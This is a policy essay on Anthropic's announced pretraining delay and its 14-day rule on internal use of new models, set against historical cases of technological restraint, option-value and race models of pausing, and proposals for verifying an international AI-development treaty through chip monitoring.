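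Reassigning staff may slow Anthropic more than delaying pretraining does. In estimating a two- or three-day effect, Lifland assumed that the company's researchers would keep working on better methods, but some of them now have other work. The effect of moving them depends on how long they stay in their new jobs, and the company has made no promise about that.

### Did anything really stop?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, which is Tech Trenches' main objection. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and needed its computers for their later training, which would make the six weeks a normal gap between two projects. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so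 publicly. That offers some protection against an invented delay, but not against an exaggerated one, since only a few senior people may know how firm the November date was.

Anthropic had also disclosed the delay to investors five weeks before Amodei announced it in November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, filed on 26 October, listed among the risks to investors that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month (NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*). The filing described the delay as a possible cost, while Amodei presented it to the public as leadership on safety.

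The prospectus is nevertheless the best evidence that Anthropic changed its plans. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal action, and for this reason even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. But the filing doesn't show how much of the delay was due to safety. According to NDTV, Anthropic told investors the delay was meant to protect model weights and other intellectual property from theft, whereas Amodei also mentioned alignment. Anthropic had a commercial reason to protect the weights, which are among its most valuable property, and a safety reason, since a thief could run a stolen model without Anthropic's safeguards.

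Anthropic kept selling new models. A week after Amodei's September essay, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that the company was considering a release to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 came out three days later. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions such updates alongside the announced pause in general releases, so it evidently did not cover every improved model.

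All of this is consistent with a delay in pretraining, because a company can sell finished models while it postpones the next generation. The delay therefore cost Anthropic little in the weeks around its share sale. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* notes that more than 80% of the company's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic could therefore lose sales later, when the next model arrives late.

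Anthropic's share price closed up 15.9% on the day of the essay (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), but this is poor evidence about that cost because, as Tech Trenches points out, funds that track a major share index had to buy the shares that day. Even if investors came to dislike the delay, they could not easily force Anthropic to end it. Under the arrangements in its prospectus, a company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. However, this also leaves the decision about whether to continue a pause with very few people.

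### Fourteen days without the newest model

Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The 14-day rule is meant to slow that development. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the wait may grow longer.

At first the rule will slow the company's research only slightly. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 10% faster than the old one. They keep using the old model during the two-week wait, so they lose only the extra 10%, or about a day and a half of work. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose two weeks of work at the old pace. The rule therefore slows research most when AI is contributing most to it, which is when slowing it would be most useful.

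It is hard to tell whether Anthropic is following the rule, because safety research is exempt. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also makes it better at engineering and a better product. Anthropic decides for itself whether such work counts as safety research. Tech Trenches adds that the company has not said whether anyone will record which projects use the new model, or publish the record.

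The rule goes further than Anthropic had seemed willing to in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the company would accept embedded evaluators even if other companies did not, but wanted other pacing measures to apply to the whole industry. He also read recursive self-improvement as its core business plan. A company with that plan gives up something by waiting even 14 days, though far less than it would under the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require of everyone.

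### What a few weeks are worth

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which Lotz (2026) also reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. The research institute Epoch AI, cited by Yeni Şafak, finds that models anyone can download trail closed ones by only about four months, and six weeks is about a third of that gap.

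These comparisons measure what Anthropic risks, but not how much safer its delay makes anyone else. If OpenAI carries on, it may produce a model as dangerous as the one Anthropic postponed, at nearly the same time. A delay by one company slows the whole field only if that company was setting the pace or if others wait too. OpenAI also lost some weeks of training in August and September, but not under an agreement with anyone, and it had resumed training before Anthropic's delay began.

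The value of the delay also depends on how a company uses it. In six weeks a company can set up a secure computing cluster or fix known software flaws, and these improvements will still protect its models after training resumes. Progress on alignment is much harder to schedule. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities, roughly ten to twenty times as long as the delay.

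### Evaluators who could check the next pause

Outside evaluators have already learned things about these companies that the public could not. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed about 80% of the speedup to the company's own use of AI. But according to Tech Trenches, the published report lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it, so readers cannot fully check the estimate.

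To verify a delay, an evaluator would first need to see the training schedule before the company changed it. Pretraining occupies huge numbers of chips for a long time, so someone with access to the main computing clusters' records could tell whether it had begun. The 14-day rule would be harder to verify, because an evaluator would also have to judge whether each project that used the new model was really about safety.

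Trade secrets should be less of an obstacle here than in METR's study, where METR needed detailed evidence about research to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving. An evaluator who had seen the original schedule could confirm, without revealing how the company trains its models, that no large pretraining run began before a given date. Anthropic could allow such a statement about its current delay before pretraining starts in January.

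## What comparisons across many technologies have found

Several researchers have compared many technologies to learn what usually happens when somebody asks for restraint, since a single pause like Anthropic's can't show that. Most of them wanted to know whether anyone could slow AI, and that influenced which cases they looked for.

### Technologies that people gave up or never built

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI, describes technologies that looked valuable but that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Maas doubts the common assumption that governments and companies always develop a powerful technology once they can. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima,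 but nobody built it. Maas also counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered. Only ten countries have built a bomb, so at least two thirds of those programmes never produced one.

Maas thinks such lists are too short. Weapons that were never built are less well remembered than those that were, and records of them may not survive. People also dismiss past restraint by assuming that the technology would never have worked. He concludes that the record of restraint is better than narrow self-interest would predict or people expected at the time.

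But some technologies on his list were delayed or passed over for reasons other than danger. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, introduced in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Electric cars lost buyers in the early 1900s partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine. These cases suggest that technology doesn't follow a fixed timetable, but Maas finds only a few in which treaties, public pressure, a country's reputation or concern about risk seems to have been decisive.

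### What restraint cost

AI Impacts, a research group, set a stricter condition, looking for cases where someone could expect to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because it would harm others. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises the first three cases, which Korzekwa's colleague Jeffrey Heninger investigated.

| Technology | What held it back | Estimate of what people gave up |
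|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | Safety rules that made new reactors very expensive | Tens of billions of dollars and thousands or tens of thousands of lives a year |
| Nuclear power in Germany | A decision to close all reactors after the Fukushima accident | $3.4 billion and 1,100 lives a year from closing half of them, against a gain of $0.2 billion |
| Cooling the planet with particles in the stratosphere | Opposition from scientists and campaigners | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century, for $1–10 billion a year |
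| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Medical ethics | A Covid-19 vaccine a few months sooner |

The nuclear study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) shows how such an estimate works. Heninger estimates that under different rules, nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so moving a fifth of that, or 0.8 billion megawatt-hours, from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion a year. It would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year, because coal kills about 25 people per million megawatt-hours, mostly through air pollution, compared with 0.03 for nuclear power.

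Both results depend on what the reactors replace. By 2022 coal supplied only about a fifth of American electricity, so the calculation assumes that nuclear power would displace all of it. If nuclear power displaced natural gas instead, it would save about 2,000 lives a year but almost no money on electricity. The vaccine estimate is just as imprecise. AI Impacts (2023) puts the loss at trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands or millions of lives, while Korzekwa, summarizing the same case, mentions a delay of more than a month and many thousands of lives.

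Korzekwa's own main doubt is about who would have received these benefits. The geoengineering study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates the net gain to one large country at around $10 billion a year, a hundredth to a thousandth of the supposed benefit to the world. An oil company would gain little, if anything. Governments and companies therefore resisted a temptation much smaller than the value the world gave up. The estimate assumes that geoengineering would work without serious side effects, which nobody has tested outdoors.

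Nuclear power is the most convincing of the three cases, because reactors clearly worked and people wanted the electricity, yet countries made different choices about the technology. France chose nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis and now gets about 70% of its electricity from it. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its reactors by 1990.

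It is less clear that anyone in the United States decided to hold back nuclear power. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, partly because regulators changed the rules during construction. For 35 years after 1978, no company began a reactor that it went on to finish. Heninger cannot tell whether opponents intended this or whether regulators had no reason to care if anyone built a plant. Korzekwa suggests it could happen without a plan, because people blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong but give them little credit for approving something good and hardly notice when they refuse it. Engineers also had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply, because fewer were under construction.

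This restraint may now be weakening. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* claims that the industry's current revival almost exclusively serves AI companies' demand for power. The institute campaigns against that expansion and may exaggerate AI's role, but a new group of wealthy customers could plausibly change the politics of nuclear power.

### The Harvard balloon experiment

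Scientists published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, wrote one. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year, but outdoor experiments remained controversial.

The Harvard professors David Keith and Frank Keutsch wanted to release particles from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure how they behaved. Frumkin and Peng date the idea for the experiment, known as SCoPEx, to about 2014. In 2019 Harvard appointed an outside committee to advise on it. Members of that committee write in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* that SCoPEx would have been the first experiment of its kind.

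The team planned a first flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for June 2021. The flight would have released no particles. It was meant to test whether the balloon could carry the equipment for later experiments, according to *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021). Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, demanded that the team cancel the project. They argued that geoengineering carried catastrophic risks and would give governments an excuse not to cut emissions.

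Within weeks the committee recommended suspending the flight, Temple (2021) reported in *Geoengineering researchers have halted plans for a balloon launch in Sweden*. The Keutsch Group agreed to wait until the committee had consulted the Swedish public, including Indigenous people. No flight followed. Shaw and Stock say in *An Update on SCoPEx* that the team told the committee in August 2023 that it had suspended work. In March 2024 Keutsch announced that he was no longer pursuing the experiment.

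HOME! Alliance (2024), a coalition of opponents, celebrated this as a defeat for geoengineering, and Harvey (2024), in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, also attributes the lack of field tests to the opposition. The timing supports that explanation for the 2021 flight. It is less clear why the team didn't try again in the next three years, and Harvard's statement gives no reason.

The experiment was unusually easy to stop because the team needed a foreign launch site and the goodwill of a university and its committee, and no investor stood to lose much. Stopping it also prolonged a circular argument that Korzekwa points out. Opponents object that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but nobody can show this without experiments.

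As with embryo editing, once academics had accepted the norm, it was tested by companies that cared less about universities' approval. In April 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets released balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Mexico, as Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* describes. Each carried less than 10 grams of sulphur, about a tenth of what an airliner emits in a minute, so they had no effect on the climate. The releases still breached the norm, and Mexico responded by banning such experiments. The climate economist Gernot Wagner told Temple (2024), in *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*, that when responsible researchers hold back, they leave room for irresponsible ones.

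### How much protest contributed

One study compares protests against six technologies: geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. These technologies had commercial or military backing somewhat like AI's, and their opponents had similar motives to AI's opponents. The study estimates how much protests raised the chance of particular outcomes. The estimated increase is 30 to 60 percentage points for the end of SCoPEx, a geoengineering experiment, 30 to 50 for Europe's halt in approving new modified crops in the late 1990s, and 1 to 15 for Sweden's decision to abandon its nuclear weapons programme.

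These estimates are rough guesses. The researcher, who disclosed having joined protests against AI, spent two to four hours on each case. An early version treated every outcome as certain once people had protested, until a reader pointed out that what happened might not have been inevitable. The estimates cover only outcomes the protesters wanted, so they can't show how often protest fails.

The comparison is more useful as evidence of how profits affect attempts to restrict a technology. In 2010 the German government extended the working lives of the country's reactors, which was expected to bring energy companies about €73 billion in extra profits. It reversed the decision the next year, after the Fukushima accident and large protests. A government can therefore override a rich industry, at least when voters are frightened and other power stations can supply the electricity. CFC makers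 were easier to persuade. By the mid-1980s the chemical company DuPont expected to profit from substitutes, and it supported the treaty that restricted CFCs.

### Nuclear lessons for AI

Hatz reviewed writing on a single comparison, between nuclear technology and AI. She searched scholarly databases and the web for English-language works that drew on nuclear history or policy to make recommendations about AI, and kept 43. They cover the first years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international agreements, and national safety rules. The works on national safety rules are the most optimistic, because regulators already know how to make the owners of nuclear plants and airlines manage risks.

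Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Researchers can use it to find terms for describing rivalry, learn from plans that failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. For example, many of the works discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. Most conclude that nobody could simply copy the agency, because inspectors can count nuclear material much more easily than monitor software.

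Many of the 43 works discuss the same few events, so they do not amount to 43 separate pieces of evidence. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendation for AI, which suited her purpose but means her review cannot show how many people studied nuclear history and found nothing in it to recommend.

### What the choice of cases hides

Maas and AI Impacts both searched for cases of restraint, so their findings don't show how common it was. A list of 40 valuable but dangerous technologies that people gave up would be the same whether there had been 50 such technologies in all, which would make restraint normal, or 2,000, which would make it rare. To find the true rate, a researcher could take everything that experts considered both promising and dangerous in a given year, such as 1960, and count how much of it people built. None of these comparisons does that. Maas is right that forgotten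 cases make restraint look rarer than it was, but nobody knows whether this outweighs the effect of searching only for cases of restraint, which makes it look more common.

There was also little demand for some technologies. Teller's giant bomb would have been of little use to a country that could already destroy any city with a smaller one. Declining to build such a weapon takes less restraint than closing working reactors.

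Cost and bureaucracy can look like restraint too. Maas's cases include the Soviet Union's slow start on long-range missiles, which he attributes to political infighting. AI Impacts lists the "AI winters", periods when funding for AI research was scarce, among the plausible cases it has not investigated. One test for restraint is whether people would have gone ahead if they had thought the technology harmless. Germany would probably have kept its reactors and Harvard would probably have flown its balloon, so both count as restraint. The Soviet missile delay and the AI winters do not. American nuclear power is hard to classify because caution was one of the reasons it became expensive.

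### The cases side by side

The next table compares calls for restraint in nuclear weapons, biology and AI with the two energy and climate cases. Unlike the lists above, it includes calls that failed.

| Case | Who asked | Who could refuse | Could others see cheating? | Money at stake | Delay | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about fission, 1939–1940 | Physicists | A few laboratories, then journals | Yes, in print | Hopes of nuclear power | None to research | From 1940 to 1946 |
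| International control of the atom, 1946 | US government | Two governments | Only with inspectors | Large state programmes | None | Never adopted |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–1952 | Government advisers | Two governments | Tests, but not research | Large state programmes | None | Never adopted |
| Pause in nuclear tests, 1958 | Scientists, then governments | Three governments | Mostly, except underground | Little | Nearly three years | Collapsed in 1961 |
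| Test ban, 1963 | Scientists, then governments | Every nuclear power; France and China did | Yes, for the tests it covered | Little | Tests moved underground | More than 60 years |
| Biological weapons, 1969–1975 | Scientists, then governments | Every government | No | Little | None in the Soviet Union | Treaty survives; Soviet Union broke it |
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Biologists in the field | Biologists in the field | Yes, once published | Little as yet | Seven months for most work | Became rules, later relaxed |
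| Bird flu research, 2012 | 39 flu researchers | A few laboratories | Yes, once published | Research grants | Just over a year | Ended by the researchers |
| US grants for risky germ research, 2014 and 2025 | White House | Few who needed grants | Partly | Research grants | 38 months, then over 18 | Review in 2017, funding ban in 2026 |
| Edited babies, since 2015 | Scientists | Any clinic with the skill | Hardly | Small but growing | Unknown | One known offender |
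| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Biologists in the field | A few laboratories | Partly, through publications | Little | Unknown | Hardly tested |
| SCoPEx, 2021 | Campaigners | One university | Yes | Little | Permanent | Start-ups ignore the norm |
| New US reactors, from the 1970s | Campaigners, then regulators | No company | Yes | Billions a year | 35 years | Now weakening |
| Calls to slow AI, 2023–2026 | Researchers, then company heads | A few companies and two governments | Only with access to the companies | About $100 billion a year by 2023 | None agreed | Never adopted |
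| AI companies' own pauses, 2026 | The companies | The same companies | Hardly | Sales of later models | Days to months | Most were temporary |

Having only a few people to persuade did not guarantee success. Only two governments mattered in 1946 and 1949, and both efforts failed, while a whole field of biologists kept to the pause of 1974. The biologists lost little by waiting, whereas each government feared that the other would gain a decisive weapon. Companies never gave up a large income for long unless they were forced to. American reactors are the one case in the table where restraint lasted for decades against large commercial interests, and those companies had to obey a regulator.

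Fifteen cases are too few to separate one cause from another, and they are not independent. The flu researchers deliberately copied the biologists of 1974, and the AI researchers of 2017 met where the biologists had met. Still, the table makes it easier to check the usual claims about how AI differs from earlier technologies.

### Where AI differs

Maas names several conditions that helped people hold back in the past: long development toward an uncertain reward with nothing to sell in the meantime, control by a single institution, and public dislike. He finds these weaker or absent in AI. The clearest contrast is that an AI company can sell each improved model and use the money to train the next, while biologists would have to work for years before a mirror cell was useful. In a reply to *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay that treats nuclear power as a precedent for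 stopping AI, a reader argues that AI's profits also come much sooner than a reactor's, so politicians will be slower to support limits. These commercial stakes probably hinder restraint more than any other difference.

AI's general usefulness also makes it harder to limit, because many people have a reason to object. Issues in Science and Technology describes a similar difficulty with the lie detector, which judges largely kept out of American courts because it was unreliable. By 1983, employers outside the federal government were still giving more than a million tests a year. Judges could enforce a limit in their own courts, but nobody had that kind of control over thousands of employers. A limit on frontier models alone would avoid some of this opposition, since businesses could keep using the models they have. But Korzekwa notes that a data centre training an AI may look much like one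 updating a search engine.

Because private companies develop AI, it is harder to slow in some ways and easier in others. Companies keep trade secrets, and none can make its rivals wait. But a government can pass laws that bind its own companies, whereas in 1946 no authority stood above the United States and the Soviet Union. If Congress and the president wanted to, they could therefore slow much of the leading work by law, without a treaty, though they could not slow Chinese companies this way.

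Restraint is harder when a technology can be copied. Someone who steals an AI model's weights can make as many copies as they like, which isn't possible with a stolen bomb. Hatz reports that nuclear technology has no direct parallel to this, and that copying could undermine controls on chips.

Chips are still the main reason to think that anyone could check a limit on AI. Training takes many of them, and only one or a few companies can carry out some stages of making the best ones. Governments could therefore watch the supply, much as the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants wanted to control uranium. Hatz cites a study of nuclear inspections by Mauricio Baker, who argues that checking an AI treaty might be no harder than checking nuclear ones if inspectors focused on chips and the methods were developed in advance. Chips are harder to find than uranium, though, because they aren't radioactive.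 The advantage of watching chips could also disappear. Groves wrongly thought the Soviets lacked good uranium. A country cut off from the best chips has a strong reason to learn to make its own, and better training methods may reduce the number needed.

Korzekwa raises two further differences between nuclear power and AI, both of which make AI harder to restrain. First, engineers learned to build better reactors by building many of them, so limits on use also slowed development, but an AI company can improve its models without selling them. Second, limits on AI may need to be more complete. Someone worried about nuclear waste would consider two power stations about twice as bad as one, so a rule that stopped most of them would remove most of the danger. If a single AI system could cause a worldwide disaster, a rule that stopped nineteen developers out of twenty might still not be enough.

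## When waiting pays, and when a rival will wait too

Whether a pause is worth having depends on what people can learn while they wait, what they lose by waiting, and whether somebody else goes ahead in the meantime. Past cases can't settle that for a particular pause. Economists have a standard way to weigh these three factors against each other, and in 2026 several researchers applied similar reasoning to AI.

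### The value of a choice that stays open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered when to develop wild land. Building destroys the wilderness permanently, while a developer who waits a year can still build. Arrow and Fisher showed that if a step is irreversible and waiting brings knowledge, waiting has a value of its own, now usually called option value, which a simple comparison of average benefits and costs leaves out.

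Suppose a country could build an AI system that nobody could withdraw afterwards. The system has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing benefits worth 100, and a 10% chance of being dangerous and doing harm worth 400. Building it now is worth 50 on average (90 minus 40), so a country that had to decide today should build. But suppose the country can wait a year while researchers look for the danger, and cancel the system if they find it. Waiting delays the benefits, a loss worth 5.

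| Choice | Result if safe (90%) | Average result if dangerous (10%) | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −400 | 50 |
| Wait; research is certain to find any danger | 95 | 0 | 85.5 |
| Wait; research finds a danger half the time | 95 | −200 | 65.5 |
| Wait; research finds nothing | 95 | −400 | 45.5 |

If the research has a 50% chance of finding the danger, waiting is worth 15.5 more than building now, because it prevents 20 of expected harm and gives up 4.5 of expected benefit. An 11% chance of finding the danger would be enough to justify waiting. But if the possible harm were 50 instead of 400, the chance would have to be 90%. Option value therefore favours delay mainly where the harm could be very large or where waiting gives up little benefit.

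### When someone else may build first

Now suppose that a rival might build the same system during the year. If it does, the country that waited gains only 60 from a safe system, because the rival controls it. The country still loses 400 if the system is dangerous, since the disaster would reach everyone. Coming second is therefore worth 14 on average (54 minus 40).

If research finds a danger half the time, waiting is worth 65.5 if the rival holds back and 14 if it doesn't, compared with 50 for building now. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance that the rival builds first is below about 30% (15.5 divided by 51.5). That limit would rise to about 50% if the research were certain to find any danger. It would fall to about 16% if the rival were careless enough to double the risk of disaster.

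The rival matters in this example only because coming second is worse than coming first. If the country received the full 100 no matter who built the system, waiting would be the better choice however likely the rival was to go ahead. The example also makes building now look better than it is, because it assumes that the rival adds no danger once the country has built its system. The rival might still build a second one.

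A country with a lead can wait for a while with little chance that its rival will get the technology first. So to judge whether America could have held off on building the hydrogen bomb, York estimated when the Soviets would have had one.

### Learning by building

The worked example also assumes that researchers can find the danger without building anything. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo model a company that learns both by building, because a larger system reveals things that a smaller one cannot, and by waiting, because some effects take time to appear. The company can expand the technology but never shrink it. It also bears less of the harm than society does, or gets more of the gains.

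The government in the model doesn't know everything the company has learned, or exactly what the company wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the government's best protection against the worst case is a speed limit, a cap on how far the company can expand the technology by each date. The government sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and revises it as evidence comes in. If the company stays below the cap, it has probably seen a reason for caution. The public gains from that hesitation because the company is more willing to gamble than the public is.

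Of the rules that give this protection, the speed limit is also the only one the government would never have reason to replace later. This is an advantage over promises like Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause, which the company dropped when keeping it seemed likely to hurt the company.

A pause is a speed limit of zero, so people can learn only by waiting. In the worked example, the country would lose by waiting if a year without building gave researchers less than an 11% chance of finding the danger. It might do better to build something slightly larger and look again. This is the best case for calling the 2023 letter premature, and it fits Amodei's complaint that the models of that time were too weak to study. But Koh and Sanguanmoo give their verdict on the letter as a comment rather than a result, and they do not estimate how much people learned from building or could have learned from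 waiting.

They add that waiting can also give people time to make a technology safer, through new laws or safety research, which makes it more valuable. But their model leaves out foreign rivals and assumes that the government can see how far the company has gone and stop it there.

### The payoffs in a race

Whether a rival goes ahead depends partly on what it expects the other side to do. Gan illustrates this with two countries that each value survival at 1 and control of AI at another 4. They share control equally unless one advances alone and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's result, and pausing subtracts 0.2. In each box, the first number is country A's result and the second is country B's.

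| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If both countries pause, for example, each has a 90% chance of surviving with half of the control, an outcome worth 3. That chance is worth 2.7, and each country loses 0.2, which leaves 2.5. Country A does better by advancing whether B pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6), and the same is true of B. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would have preferred the 2.5 from both pausing.

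Gan chose these values for illustration and says that the figures for survival and control are not based on evidence. The temptation to cheat depends on these values. If the others stayed the same but each government believed that advancing alone carried more than a 34% chance of catastrophe, neither would want to break a pause that the other was keeping, though each would still need to convince the other that it believed this.

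### Why an agreement has a clock

Where the temptation remains, monitoring can remove it. Suppose both countries have agreed to pause and one secretly advances. If the other finds out in time, it resumes its own work and both end up in the race, which is worth 1.0 to each. If it doesn't, the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating is then worth less on average than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement, as long as the chance of discovery in time is above about 32% (0.7 divided by 2.2).

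"In time" means before the cheat overtakes the leader. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less and less left to copy. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. If both honored the pause for a year and the follower then cheated, it could catch up in 8.6 months. After two years it could do so in 5.7 months, even though neither country's AI would have improved during the pause.

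Inspectors therefore have to discover cheating faster as the pause goes on, which makes monitoring more expensive. After 18.9 months, sufficient monitoring would cost the two countries more than they gain from the agreement. That figure changes a great deal under different assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes a month after cheating is found | 14.8 |
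| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Both countries do equal safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| The follower matches the leader's computing power and copies nothing | It cannot start |

These dates shouldn't be read as forecasts, because Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that a cheat cannot change its mind, and that being overtaken even briefly is decisive. The last assumption matters because, in his simulation, a follower that cheated while the leader waited out the whole three-year pause would lose its source of ideas once it was in front, so the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

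He also assumes in his main results that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. On that assumption, a two-year joint pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe. If the second country also completes its programme, the chance is 79%.

Greater danger can also make an agreement harder to enforce. In Gan's underlying scenario, a race that starts immediately has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A government that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join that race, so its threat to resume would be empty. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, but by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive.

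Even where the agreement holds, the chance of discovering a violation is only 32%. That is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but about two out of three attempts would still go undetected. To cut that to one in ten, inspectors would need to work about six times as intensively, and neither country in the example would pay for that.

The time available to respond shrinks only because computing power keeps growing, so it would stop shrinking if the agreement also froze each country's research capacity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes limits on chip production among its proposed controls, and Gan's model gives a good reason to want them.

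### What inspectors would have to watch

Instruments on another continent can detect a nuclear explosion but not a training run, so inspectors would have to monitor the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, contains a full draft treaty for such monitoring. Its four authors, including Barnett, work at MIRI and believe that superintelligence built too early could cause human extinction, so they accept drawbacks that someone less worried would reject.

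The proposed treaty would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would find existing chips through records, power use and intelligence work, and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report what each chip was doing.

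Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that would enforce a limit on computation and licences that a chip would need to run, but concede that these hardware controls need further research. An agreement made before the controls are ready would therefore depend on letting foreign inspectors into data centres. The Soviet Union refused such inspections of its atomic plants in 1946.

The treaty's most controversial provision would also restrict research. Better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year, according to the draft. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the treaty's limit in a little over four years. Barnett cites estimates as high as a factor of 60 a year, which would shorten the wait to just over one year. Research would be checked mainly through interviews and whistleblowers. The hope is that a secret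 programme would struggle to recruit unnoticed, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

They admit that no government is currently willing to sign the agreement, and that a secret state project or a country that stays out could defeat it.

### Losing the ability to check

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett asks which developments would leave governments unable to impose such limits later. He thinks governments could still reverse some political obstacles, such as the influence of AI companies or a refusal to admit inspectors. Chips would be difficult to find again once they had spread to many small owners. He considers it almost impossible to undo advances in training methods or the creation of a dangerous model.

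Several of these changes are under way. Companies are publishing methods for training one model across many scattered sites, which would let a developer use clusters too small to attract inspection. Smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips to more countries, although most of the world's AI computing power is still in a few large data centres. Tracking new chips from the factory is still much easier than finding old ones.

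Barnett proposes requiring chips to report their location in order to work, selling small customers computing time instead of chips, and controlling the spread of chip-making equipment. None of these measures slows AI today, but they keep a later pause possible, and option value gives a rough idea of what that is worth. If there were a one-in-five chance that the country in the worked example would someday want the wait worth 15.5, keeping it available would be worth up to about 3 now. Barnett's case is therefore strongest for measures that have small downsides.

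### How far behind Chinese developers are

In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated how a slowdown by American companies would affect Chinese AI. It put Chinese models about six to seven months behind American ones, and estimated that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow the American lead.

The shorter figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which compares models by their public release dates. ChinaTalk suggests the real gap may be about two months longer, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. The longer figure builds on work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on how AI has improved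 with computing power in the past. The institute estimates that Chinese companies recover half of that lead by distilling American models.

The author adds other advantages of coming second, such as buying training data more cheaply a few months later and learning which methods worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which academics came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

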